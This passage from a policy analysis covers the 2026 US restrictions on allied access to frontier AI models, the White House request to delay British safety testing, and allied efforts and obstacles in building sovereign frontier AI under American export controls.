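Foreign partners did not get Mythos as soon as the controls ended. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the wider group of American and international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1.

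### OpenAI's staggered release

The government meanwhile asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June and called the arrangement a short-term step towards a wider release.

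OpenAI officially had a choice, because Trump's executive order promised that the voluntary process would not become a licensing regime. But according to University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said that the process did not exist yet. The company had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. By 10 July, both companies had received the government's approval for their latest models before releasing them widely, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The White House still called the system voluntary, but CNBC reported later that month that the government also had to approve the companies' lists of early partners.

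### Who asked the companies to bypass British testers?

Britain's AI Security Institute still had early access in June. Anthropic said it had worked with the institute and the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

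The claim that the White House had asked for this came later, from a single news story. Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Their sources were a senior American official and one other person (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Most other coverage repeated Politico, so the claim rests on its two sources and the British official. This is fairly good evidence because it includes people from both governments.

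The American official gave Politico two reasons. Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and the developers were "American companies". The official also said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. But Britain tested Fable before its June launch, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless American testers had gone first.

The hold did not last. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). It is not clear why the administration changed its mind.

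### Did allies have any special status?

Being an American ally made no difference under Lutnick's directive of 12 June, which treated British and Russian civil servants alike. Starmer asked for an exemption and did not get one. The letter of 26 June let foreign engineers at listed American companies use Mythos while allied governments waited, which shows that by then the US government cared more about a user's institution than their nationality.

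Britain had some privileges that ordinary customers lack, such as testing models before release. But these depended on voluntary arrangements with the companies rather than a treaty, and the White House could suspend them with a request. The McMahon Act of 1946 had also made no exception for Britain, which waited twelve years for one. In 2026 most British users got Fable back in under three weeks, and the institute's early access was in doubt for about six. Being an ally seems to have mattered more to how soon officials restored access than to whether they cut it off.

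### Was the target domestic cybersecurity?

The harm to allies may have been a side effect of an attempt to protect American computers. An American official told the Financial Times in June that fixing the flaw in Fable's safeguards could end the dispute, and the controls did end soon after Anthropic fixed it. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 also applied to most Americans, and a government mainly trying to keep allies weak would have had no reason to restrict its own citizens.

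The obvious objection is that the directive named foreigners, yet if Fable could help criminals break into banks, it could help American criminals as easily as French ones. Lutnick probably used export law because his department can restrict exports immediately but has no comparable power to recall a model from the American market. Mayer Brown similarly describes the department as having "activated the tools at its disposal". A blunt law can therefore harm allies even when officials have a different aim.

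Anthropic's tests cast doubt on how serious the danger was. The company found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also said government testers had found its safeguards extremely strong. Officials may have acted before checking the evidence.

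Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. The Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting over that designation in court. The administration denied any connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, linked the order to his own criticism of the company. A grudge can't explain why the White House made similar requests of OpenAI, or why, according to The Irish Times, American agencies kept using Anthropic's most advanced models.

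Cybersecurity was probably the main motive in June, but concern about foreign access was part of it. Officials were already worried about the South Korean company's links to China. In September, the White House deliberately put British testers behind American ones for access to new models, so the harm to Britain, though modest, was no longer accidental.

### What does the quick reversal prove?

Several people argued that the restrictions were doing the United States too much harm. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that in June David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. The Next Web's *The White House is now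 deciding who gets access* quotes Sacks's response: "This is how you lose the AI race." Customers who can't rely on American models may well try Chinese ones.

But the government may also have lifted the controls because it had got what it wanted. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had fixed the flaw and promised closer cooperation, and the White House had gained more say over new models. On this view, the cut-off worked as a threat, and Washington ended it in return for these concessions.

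Both explanations are plausible, but the different treatment of the two models gives some support to the first, because Washington seems to have relented fastest where restriction was most expensive. Fable, which had a huge commercial market, came back worldwide at once. Mythos had far fewer users, and foreign partners waited much longer for it.

The quick reversal in June is also a poor guide to how long the next cut-off would last. American customers lost Fable along with everyone else because Anthropic had no quick way to tell who was American, and their complaints gave the government a reason to restore access quickly. If AI companies learn to check nationality, or sell their best models only to approved institutions, Washington could shut out an ally without inconveniencing any American. It could already do this with Mythos. This would lower the cost, C, in the simple rule for obstruction,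 so a restriction could last longer.

### From an American model to an ally's own

Refusing to supply a technology is different from stopping an ally from making it. The United States would not sell Japan the F-22, but it tolerated Japan's work on a stealth fighter. American officials seemed to draw the same distinction in 2026. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the administration blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for not having a robust AI industry of its own. At face value, the criticism invited Europe to build one, though this carried little risk while no European company was near the frontier, and the officials may have meant companies that would build products on American models.

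The fears behind the June directive would apply more strongly to an ally's own frontier model. Fable ran on servers controlled by an American company, which added a safeguard when the government objected and shut the model down within hours of being ordered to. Washington could not count on a laboratory in Paris or Tokyo to do either. An official who worried that a South Korean company might expose Mythos to China would presumably worry more about a comparable model built in South Korea, especially if American agencies had never tested it.

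That worry is much weaker if the ally stays about six months behind the leaders, because anyone can already download a similar model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions on valuable technology will not fully prevent its spread. Kimi K2.7's success with the flaws in Amazon's report is a small example of this.

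The episode should only slightly change an estimate of whether Washington would oppose an ally's frontier model, because fear of cyberattacks could have led it to issue the June directive either way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone had thought opposition and acceptance equally likely. If a government inclined to oppose such a model had a 60 per cent chance of issuing the directive, and one inclined to accept it had a 40 per cent chance, the directive would raise the probability of opposition from 50 to 60 per cent.

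The cut-off probably had a larger effect on what allies want. They learned that they could lose a model overnight for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The obvious fallback is an open-weight model, but Rogoyski and Woodward, in a University of Surrey paper, think this is only a partial solution. The best such models are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If it asked allies to do the same, both their main supply and their fallback could depend on American policy. Restoring access quickly may reduce the pressure to build an alternative, much as a security guarantee reduces an ally's interest in nuclear weapons, though there is no sign that officials restored Fable for that reason.

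The terms Anthropic accepted suggest what Washington might ask of an allied laboratory. The company promised American agencies early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about misuse and about ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. An ally could agree to all of this and still train and release models as it chose. But in practice, American companies also waited for the government's approval before their main releases that summer, and an ally that did the same would no longer have an independent capability.

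## Have the United States and China helped or hindered partners building AI?

Several American allies were funding their own AI models before the June cut-off. They train these models mostly on American chips, so hardware rules are the American rules that matter most to these projects. Washington has changed those rules several times since January 2025.

### What allies have built

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. Samsung led the round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as a co-leader. Nvidia and several American venture capital firms also took part. Mistral plans to spend the money on research and on computing capacity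 for training. It also rents out data-centre capacity and hosts other companies' models. Brookings sees this as a sign of how hard it is for a European developer to stand alone, and notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

The same month, Canada's Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026). Cohere (2026) advertised the result as the "first transatlantic sovereign AI solution". The merger adds little to either country's chance of reaching the frontier. Aleph Alpha has moved away from developing frontier models and now makes software that helps customers use AI, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Cohere sells models that businesses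 and governments can run on their own computers, and has about $240 million in annual recurring revenue. The more useful partner may be the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. It will invest €500 million and is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. Regulators still had to approve the merger when the companies announced it.

South Korea runs its national AI programme as a contest. The government gives computing power to groups of companies, drops the weakest at each stage, and wants the winners to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's biggest internet company, whose entry included a component from Alibaba's Qwen, a family of Chinese models. The organisers wanted models that Korean companies had trained themselves, which is a stricter test of independence than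 most governments apply.

Japan has chosen a narrower aim and is backing Noetra, a company with 44 investors that is developing models for robots, factories and transport. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Britain has set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, mainly to support companies and research. Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

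The European Union has the largest plan. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings points out that five American companies may spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone.

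Most of these efforts are tiny compared with the 3 million Blackwell chips Leicht guesses a frontier project would need. Even if each Rubin chip could do the work of five Blackwells, Noetra's cluster would supply less than 5 per cent of the computing power Leicht thinks is necessary. Seven full gigafactories would come much closer, with about 700,000 chips, but they would be spread across several countries and serve many users besides a single model developer.

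### How far behind are they?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far allied models trail the frontier. The best open-weight models trailed it by four to seven months in 2026, which is a rough lower limit for allied models. Those open-weight models were Chinese, and Mistral and the Korean developers, who also publish many of their models, were probably further behind. The estimates that put Mistral and Cohere below California's legal threshold also suggest a larger gap.

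South Korea has more notable AI models than its size would suggest. According to its science ministry, Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 includes 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, and the list gained four more Korean models in the first half of 2026. A model can be notable for its size or popularity without being among the best, and Brookings judges that the Korean models do not match the leading American and Chinese systems. But they show that South Korea has several teams that can train a large model from scratch. This ability is similar to nuclear latency, and the United States has so far sold South Korea the equipment to increase it.

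### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which specified in detail where companies could build frontier AI. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying the rule would ensure "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". Sullivan evidently did not object in principle to an ally hosting frontier training.

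The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted most sales to a favoured group. BIS (2025) listed eighteen members besides the United States: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and eleven countries in western and northern Europe. Companies based in those places could import any number of chips. In return, they had to promise to get American permission before passing the chips to companies based outside the group or renting them to such companies to train the most advanced models.

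The list left out nineteen of NATO's thirty-two members, including Poland and the Baltic states, although all of them had a defence treaty with the United States. BIS gave each unlisted country, except those under an American arms embargo, a basic limit for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance". One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores about 15,800 on this measure of chip speed, so the limit was about 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 if the country's government gave Washington security assurances. Companies with special approval could build data centres outside the limit, but Poland could hardly have planned a frontier project on those terms.

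The rule also restricted American cloud companies. To get a single approval to build data centres around the world, a company had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the favoured group.

The part about trained parameters, or weights, applied most directly to an ally's own model. BIS proposed to control the export of weights from closed models that had taken at least 10^26 operations to train. The controls would also cover weights produced abroad if the data centre used chips subject to American export law and the weights were "destined to any location worldwide". If Mistral had trained such a model in France on Nvidia chips, it could have sent the weights to a Japanese company without a licence, provided that the company stored them securely. It would have needed a licence from Washington to send them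 to a Polish or Indian company, and Washington planned to refuse most such requests.

The rule exempted every open-weight model, and every closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. An allied developer would therefore have come under American control only when its closed model surpassed the best open-weight model, which is roughly when American officials would have started to take it seriously. The developer could still have avoided control by publishing the model's weights, although this would have spread the technology more widely than any sale to Poland.

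The eighteen allies could have trained and run their own models without asking Washington, but Washington would have had a say in who else could hold a copy. At least for the allies Washington trusts most, this fits the liberal expectation that a patron restricts its rival and largely accepts its friends. Poland's position was closer to what a realist would predict.

None of this had much practical effect. In May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The chip industry and several partner governments had objected to the rule. BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, when it dropped the control on model weights and with it Washington's claim over allies'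 models. BIS kept a provision that applies American export law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whoever buys them, so Washington still claims authority over the chips its allies need.

### Selling the American package

The Trump administration put more effort into selling American AI than into rationing it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a race for global dominance and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It also predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Allies enlarge the American ecosystem when they buy American chips and models, but they might set different standards if they had their own models.

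On the day the plan came out, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an export programme. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for "allies and partners worldwide". A country that takes the whole package gets its models from an American company, so it has less reason to pay for its own. Britain gave up its satellite launcher for much the same reason, because American rockets were cheaper.

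The Action Plan also recommends that Washington press allies to copy American export controls and not sell China anything that American companies may not sell it. If allies refused, the United States could use tariffs or apply its export law to goods they make with American technology. These measures are aimed at China, but they would fall on Dutch and Japanese companies that make chip equipment. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe expects the plan's security provisions to affect the whole AI industry, not only defence contractors.

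The biggest early buyers under the new approach were in the Gulf. In May 2025, the week BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, Trump announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what its basic limit under the old rule would have allowed over three years. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati company, and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the first large sales to G42 and HUMAIN, a Saudi state company, allowing each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

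The campus could in principle support a frontier project, since five gigawatts is at the low end of what Leicht thinks one would draw. But American companies are due to control most of the chips, which would leave the Emirates in a position similar to Britain's with Google DeepMind. G42 had already cut its ties with Chinese suppliers, and the Emirates agreed to invest in data centres in the United States, as Washington also wanted something in return.

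Neither Gulf state has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, yet both were to get far more chips than Poland could have counted on under Biden's rule. The comparison is imperfect because the two administrations had different policies, but it suggests that capital, cheap energy and distance from China can do more than a treaty to help a buyer get chips. Even these buyers want more certainty. After the June cut-off, an Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should help design American controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

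### Pax Silica and sovereignty

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, chips, energy and computing that AI needs. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in late June, after initial French opposition, while European governments were still waiting to regain access to Mythos.

Pax Silica is mainly a defence against Chinese pressure on supply chains, but it might also limit what allies do together. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter that told governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was probably a new Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. Brookings points out that the draft never mentions China and is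 worded broadly enough to cover a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it, so it shows only that someone in the State Department was considering such a demand.

American officials use the word "sovereignty" but define it in a way that suits an exporter. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, and that no country could realistically do everything alone. The administration also offered to include leading companies from partner countries in American export packages, which would make some allied developers junior partners.

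In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Michael Froman, a former US trade representative, describes the "quasi-sovereign" products that American companies now sell. Amazon's version for Europe has a European board and staff, and runs only on European soil. Froman thinks such services may be "the closest our allies come to true digital sovereignty". They keep data at home, but the technology still comes from American companies.

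Washington has been less accommodating when governments try to favour their own suppliers. It complained for years about a proposed EU security certificate for cloud services. Early drafts would have required the most sensitive data to stay with companies not subject to foreign law, but a 2024 draft dropped those requirements after Americans and several EU governments objected. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had told its diplomats to lobby against foreign laws on data sovereignty. That summer, as the two sides prepared for talks on technology, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

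This pressure is about market access. No cloud rule would produce a frontier model, but preferences in public contracts could give a company like Mistral the steady customers it needs to pay for research, much as launching European governments' satellites gave Ariane its first business. If the United States succeeded in ending such preferences, it would make it harder for allies to build models, even without objecting to their doing so.

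### The licensing rule of November 2026

American export controls had kept many advanced chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop these rentals, which BIS (2026) described as "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, and operators must count linked data centres together. Operators that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence.

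The requirement applies everywhere, so a data centre in Britain or Japan needs American permission to keep a large Chinese customer. It does not restrict what British or Japanese companies train there, and it might help them by freeing chips that Chinese companies had been renting.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which is a US treaty ally, because BIS thinks chips sold there may end up in China. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. If Microsoft and a Thai company each built a data centre in Bangkok, only the Thai company would normally need a licence. Smuggling is a real concern, and officials may find American companies easier to supervise. But the exemption also benefits American cloud companies, as the conditions on Symphonie benefited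 Comsat.

BIS had targeted Chinese companies throughout. After it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it still required licences for chips going to Chinese companies abroad, as it reminded exporters in May (BIS, 2026). But in January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell China some chips a generation behind the best.

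The November rule could also affect allies indirectly. If Chinese developers have less computing power, their open-weight models may fall further behind the frontier. Those models are the allies' main fallback if they lose access to American models.

| Measure | Main target | What it means for a close ally | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, chip limits | China, through other countries | Few limits for eighteen partners, but caps for most of NATO's members | Never enforced, now removed |
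| Diffusion Rule, model weights | Spread of the best closed models | American control over exports of the ally's own model | Never enforced, now removed |
| Action Plan | China | Pressure to copy American export controls | Current policy |
| Export programme | Chinese competitors | An offer of American chips and models together | Current policy |
| Pax Silica | Chinese control of supplies | Cooperation on supply chains, perhaps with limits on rival groups | In force, but the draft letter's status is unknown |
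| Opposition to data-sovereignty laws | Rules that favour local suppliers | Fewer protected customers for the ally's companies | Continuing, according to press reports |
| November 2026 rule | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Licences for data centres with large Chinese customers, and for most chip sales to Thailand | In force |

### Builders or customers?

The measures that apply to allies because they are allies mostly concern sales. Only the control on model weights dealt directly with an ally's own frontier model, and it is no longer in force.

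Allies have also been able to buy chips in large numbers. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, for the government and four large companies. Two days later, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said that only the United States should have the most advanced Blackwell chips. If that had become policy, it would have stopped allies from building models almost immediately. But sales to allies continued, and within weeks the administration approved Blackwell exports to the Gulf as well.

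Trump's criticism of Europe's weak AI industry also counts against the idea that Washington wants Europe to stay dependent. "They're losing their way entrepreneurially," he told Axios in 2026. But he was partly attacking European energy and environmental policy, and he spoke while the United States was, in his words, "leading everybody by a lot".

The export programme includes both hardware and models, so it suits American chipmakers, which gain from allied labs, as well as American model developers, which compete with those labs. The government can therefore avoid choosing between the two industries. Nvidia has also invested in one allied lab, France's Mistral.

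The United States therefore seems to want allies mainly as customers, and to accept allied builders as long as they are customers too. On the five-step scale this is toleration, with some pressure to protect American sales, though so far it has extended only to builders that are well behind. An ally could not rely on it for long. A frontier project might take four years, and in under two American policy went from worldwide licensing to open selling, and then to new licences for five countries.

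### China and its partners

China gives other countries finished models more freely than the United States does, mainly because its companies publish them. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its model for South-East Asian languages that was built on Alibaba's Qwen. The programme had earlier used an American model.

Cheap Chinese models help partners use AI but may discourage them from building it. Brookings argues that these models weaken the commercial case for training another general-purpose one. Partners also can't count on getting new open models, since Alibaba has kept some of its largest ones closed.

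China is less generous with the chips and technology needed to build AI. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips themselves, so China has few to sell abroad. Since 2020 the government has required licences to export certain AI technologies, and in January 2026 it began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, under its export and investment rules. These controls seem designed mainly to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese technology and engineers, and there is little sign that Beijing has used them to hinder a partner building its own model.

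China is also building the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to rival American-led groups. It began in July 2026 with 29 founding members. If it eventually pooled chips or training methods, that would be better evidence of China's policy towards partners than its open-weight models, which anyone can download, including China's rivals.

China's treatment of its allies is hard to compare with America's because China has so few. Its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea, which is under United Nations sanctions and has no realistic way to buy enough chips for frontier AI. Pakistan and Russia work closely with China but have no such treaty with it, and neither has a model near the frontier. No partner has yet asked China for help building frontier AI, as China asked the Soviet Union for help building nuclear weapons in 1957.

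## How could a great power stop an ally's AI project, and could the ally resist?

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* within days of the June cut-off. It is probably the most detailed public plan for an allied frontier project, so it is a good guide to where Washington could intervene. Leicht was not an enthusiast for such projects. His *Import Imperatives* had argued in April that middle powers were exceedingly unlikely to develop frontier AI, and in February *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) had advised them to compete at using AI instead. He expects some readers to treat the plan as a proposal and others as proof that no government would attempt such a project.

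### What the project would cost

Leicht puts the total at roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to reduce political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
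| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht based the largest item on the computing power that one major American lab already plans to add. With few customers at first, the project would need less computing power to answer requests, but perhaps more for research. His figure for 3 million Blackwell-class chips works out at $92,000 to $100,000 each, including the data centre. He assumes the project would pay more than the big American companies because it would be inexperienced and entering a crowded market. It would also have to rent chips while it built its own data centres. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for one of xAI's clusters, so $25 billion would rent something similar for 20 months.

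The staffing estimate is rougher. It includes $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, and another $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their employers. But 150 senior researchers earning $5–8 million a year would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting that figure would lower the total by about 1 per cent. An error in the computing estimate would matter far more, since doubling that estimate would raise the total to roughly $760–810 billion.

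Leicht, who says he is no expert on chips and data centres, is fairly confident only of the order of magnitude. That June, he told 80,000 Hours that he expected each six months of delay to add about $100 billion.

The $80 billion for reducing political opposition would fund measures such as cheaper electricity for industry and grants to regions that host data centres. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes". He includes it because an election lost over electricity prices could end the project as surely as Washington could.

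His coalition would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. The EU has money and industry but no frontier lab, Canada has researchers, and Australia has good sites for data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he doubts they could be relied on to do so because they need American protection. A single company, organised like an American lab, would absorb the useful teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company. The project would cost an average of $125 billion a year, about 0.5% of the founding members' combined economic output.

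### What Washington could do

Leicht expects American pressure to spread from AI to trade and security, where the United States has more power over its allies.

| Tool | How soon it would hurt | Cost to Washington | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chip licences | Weeks, for undelivered chips | Lost sales for Nvidia, though other buyers are waiting | Supercomputers for France, 1965 |
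| Cutting off coding agents | Hours | Very low | Fable and Mythos, 2026 |
| Restricting recruitment | Months | Moderate, since it could deter foreign researchers | Limits on Americans working for Chinese chip plants, 2022 |
| Buying promising firms | Months | Low, and perhaps profitable | Google and DeepMind, 2014 |
| Tariffs | Weeks or months | Higher prices at home, and retaliation | Japanese semiconductors, 1987 |
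| Withholding intelligence | Days | Allies may share less in return | New Zealand, 1985, and Ukraine, 2025 |
| Threatening the security guarantee | Days | Very high | South Korea, 1975 |
| Separate offers to members | Months | Low | Chips for the Emirati company G42 after it dropped Chinese suppliers |

Washington could probably stop the project by refusing export licences for the chips early. It has the legal powers, one American company supplies the chips, and American customers would buy whatever Europe could not. Leicht doubts that a government that restricted Fable would let allies import the chips to make their own version. If deliveries ran evenly over four years, a refusal after 18 months would leave the project with about 1.1 million of its 3 million chips. Those would keep working, so Washington would gain most by refusing before the first large shipment, as it did with South Korea's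 plutonium plant. Leicht adds in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Washington could also stop a foreign company from renting chips in American data centres.

Washington might even sell chips to China while refusing them to Europe. Leicht explains that American officials hesitate to cut China off partly because that would push it to make better chips of its own, and they would worry less about Europe doing the same.

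Nvidia would be the project's strongest supporter in Washington, because it doesn't want to depend on a few customers. But its support has offered less protection since June. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) describes Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, as perhaps the most influential opponent of a hard line on China. By November, Huang had lost much of that influence amid a scandal over chips smuggled to China. Nvidia might still lobby for a European customer, but officials who distrust its advice on China may not trust it on Europe either.

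The project would spend only about $2 billion a year on coding agents, so Washington could cut them off at almost no cost to American business. Leicht hopes that OpenAI might sell agents even if Anthropic refused, but a government order could cover both. The project could fall back on open-weight Chinese models, but its engineers would then work more slowly than their American competitors while trying to catch up.

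**Recruitment.** Leicht calls hiring from the American labs "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because recruits bring knowledge of unpublished methods. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, and some left their jobs there within days. It has never imposed such a rule on an ally. A similar rule would not stop a French researcher from going home, although American law could still restrict what that researcher shared. Washington may not need to act if, as Leicht expects, the labs' growing secrecy between teams leaves each departing employee with less to take.

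**Buying firms.** An American company could end an ally's independent AI project by buying the firm behind it, without any government order. Mistral's €21 billion valuation is a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies spend in a year. According to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, the US government itself tried to buy the Swedish company Ericsson in 2018 to catch up in mobile networks. An allied government can block a sale if it has the legal power and notices in time, so a purchase is most likely to succeed when officials have not yet understood the company's importance.

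**Trade and intelligence.** Tariffs are a clumsy way to stop a data centre, but they would hurt the ally's carmakers and farmers, who have no stake in the project and would lobby their government to drop it. Withholding intelligence would work faster. The United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, and CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* says that this and a pause in weapons deliveries made Europeans fear similar treatment.

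New Zealand is a closer precedent, since it was a treaty ally. In 1985 it refused a visit by an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back intelligence sharing and in 1986 suspended its security guarantee, but New Zealand kept its ban on such visits. New Zealand had no hostile neighbour and could do without the guarantee, but EU members such as Poland and Estonia could not.

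The United States could threaten to withdraw its security guarantee. Kennedy considered withdrawing troops over the prospect of a West German nuclear bomb, but a threat to abandon Europe over an AI project would be harder to believe, and the United States could lose its bases there. Besch and Varma report that senior Europeans already discuss a nuclear deterrent of their own and a payments system that avoids the dollar. An open threat would strengthen the case for both. Even without one, the most exposed countries would probably stay out of the project for fear of losing US protection.

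**Separate offers.** A great power could break up a joint project by offering its members separate deals. Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse an offer of large American data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* makes the same point about eastern Europe, which needs American troops to deter Russia. Small risks of defection add up. If ten governments paid for the project and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all ten would remain after four years would be about 13 per cent.

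The project could survive some departures. Under Leicht's proposal, members would irreversibly commit most of their money, staff and data centres, and a member that left early would forfeit its share of the company. These rules would make leaving expensive but also make cautious governments slower to join. Separate offers to individual governments therefore seem the most useful American tool after chip licences. They cost little, appear friendly and bring business to American companies.

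### Could the allies hit back?

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" against a chip ban. If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, coalition members would withhold things that American AI needs, such as ASML's lithography machines. Nvidia would suffer quickly from a shortage of chipmaking capacity, so Leicht expects it to press Washington to back down. The coalition would demand only that Washington keep selling chips. He calls the shield "a highly risky bet", because the coalition could not easily use the same leverage to bargain for access to American models.

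| Reply | How soon it would hurt the United States | Who would have to agree | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold Dutch lithography machines | Months if ASML stopped servicing, longer for new machines | The Netherlands, with European support | Controls on American parts, and tariffs |
| Withhold Korean memory | Weeks or months | South Korea | Pressure over troops and chipmaking equipment |
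| Withhold Taiwanese chips | Weeks | Taiwan | Loss of arms and protection |
| Switch off American data centres | Hours, once they exist | The host governments | An end to American investment |
| Get AI companies to lobby | Weeks | Hardly anyone | Little, though Washington might punish the companies |
| Turn to China | Years for most benefits | Most of the coalition | The most severe available |

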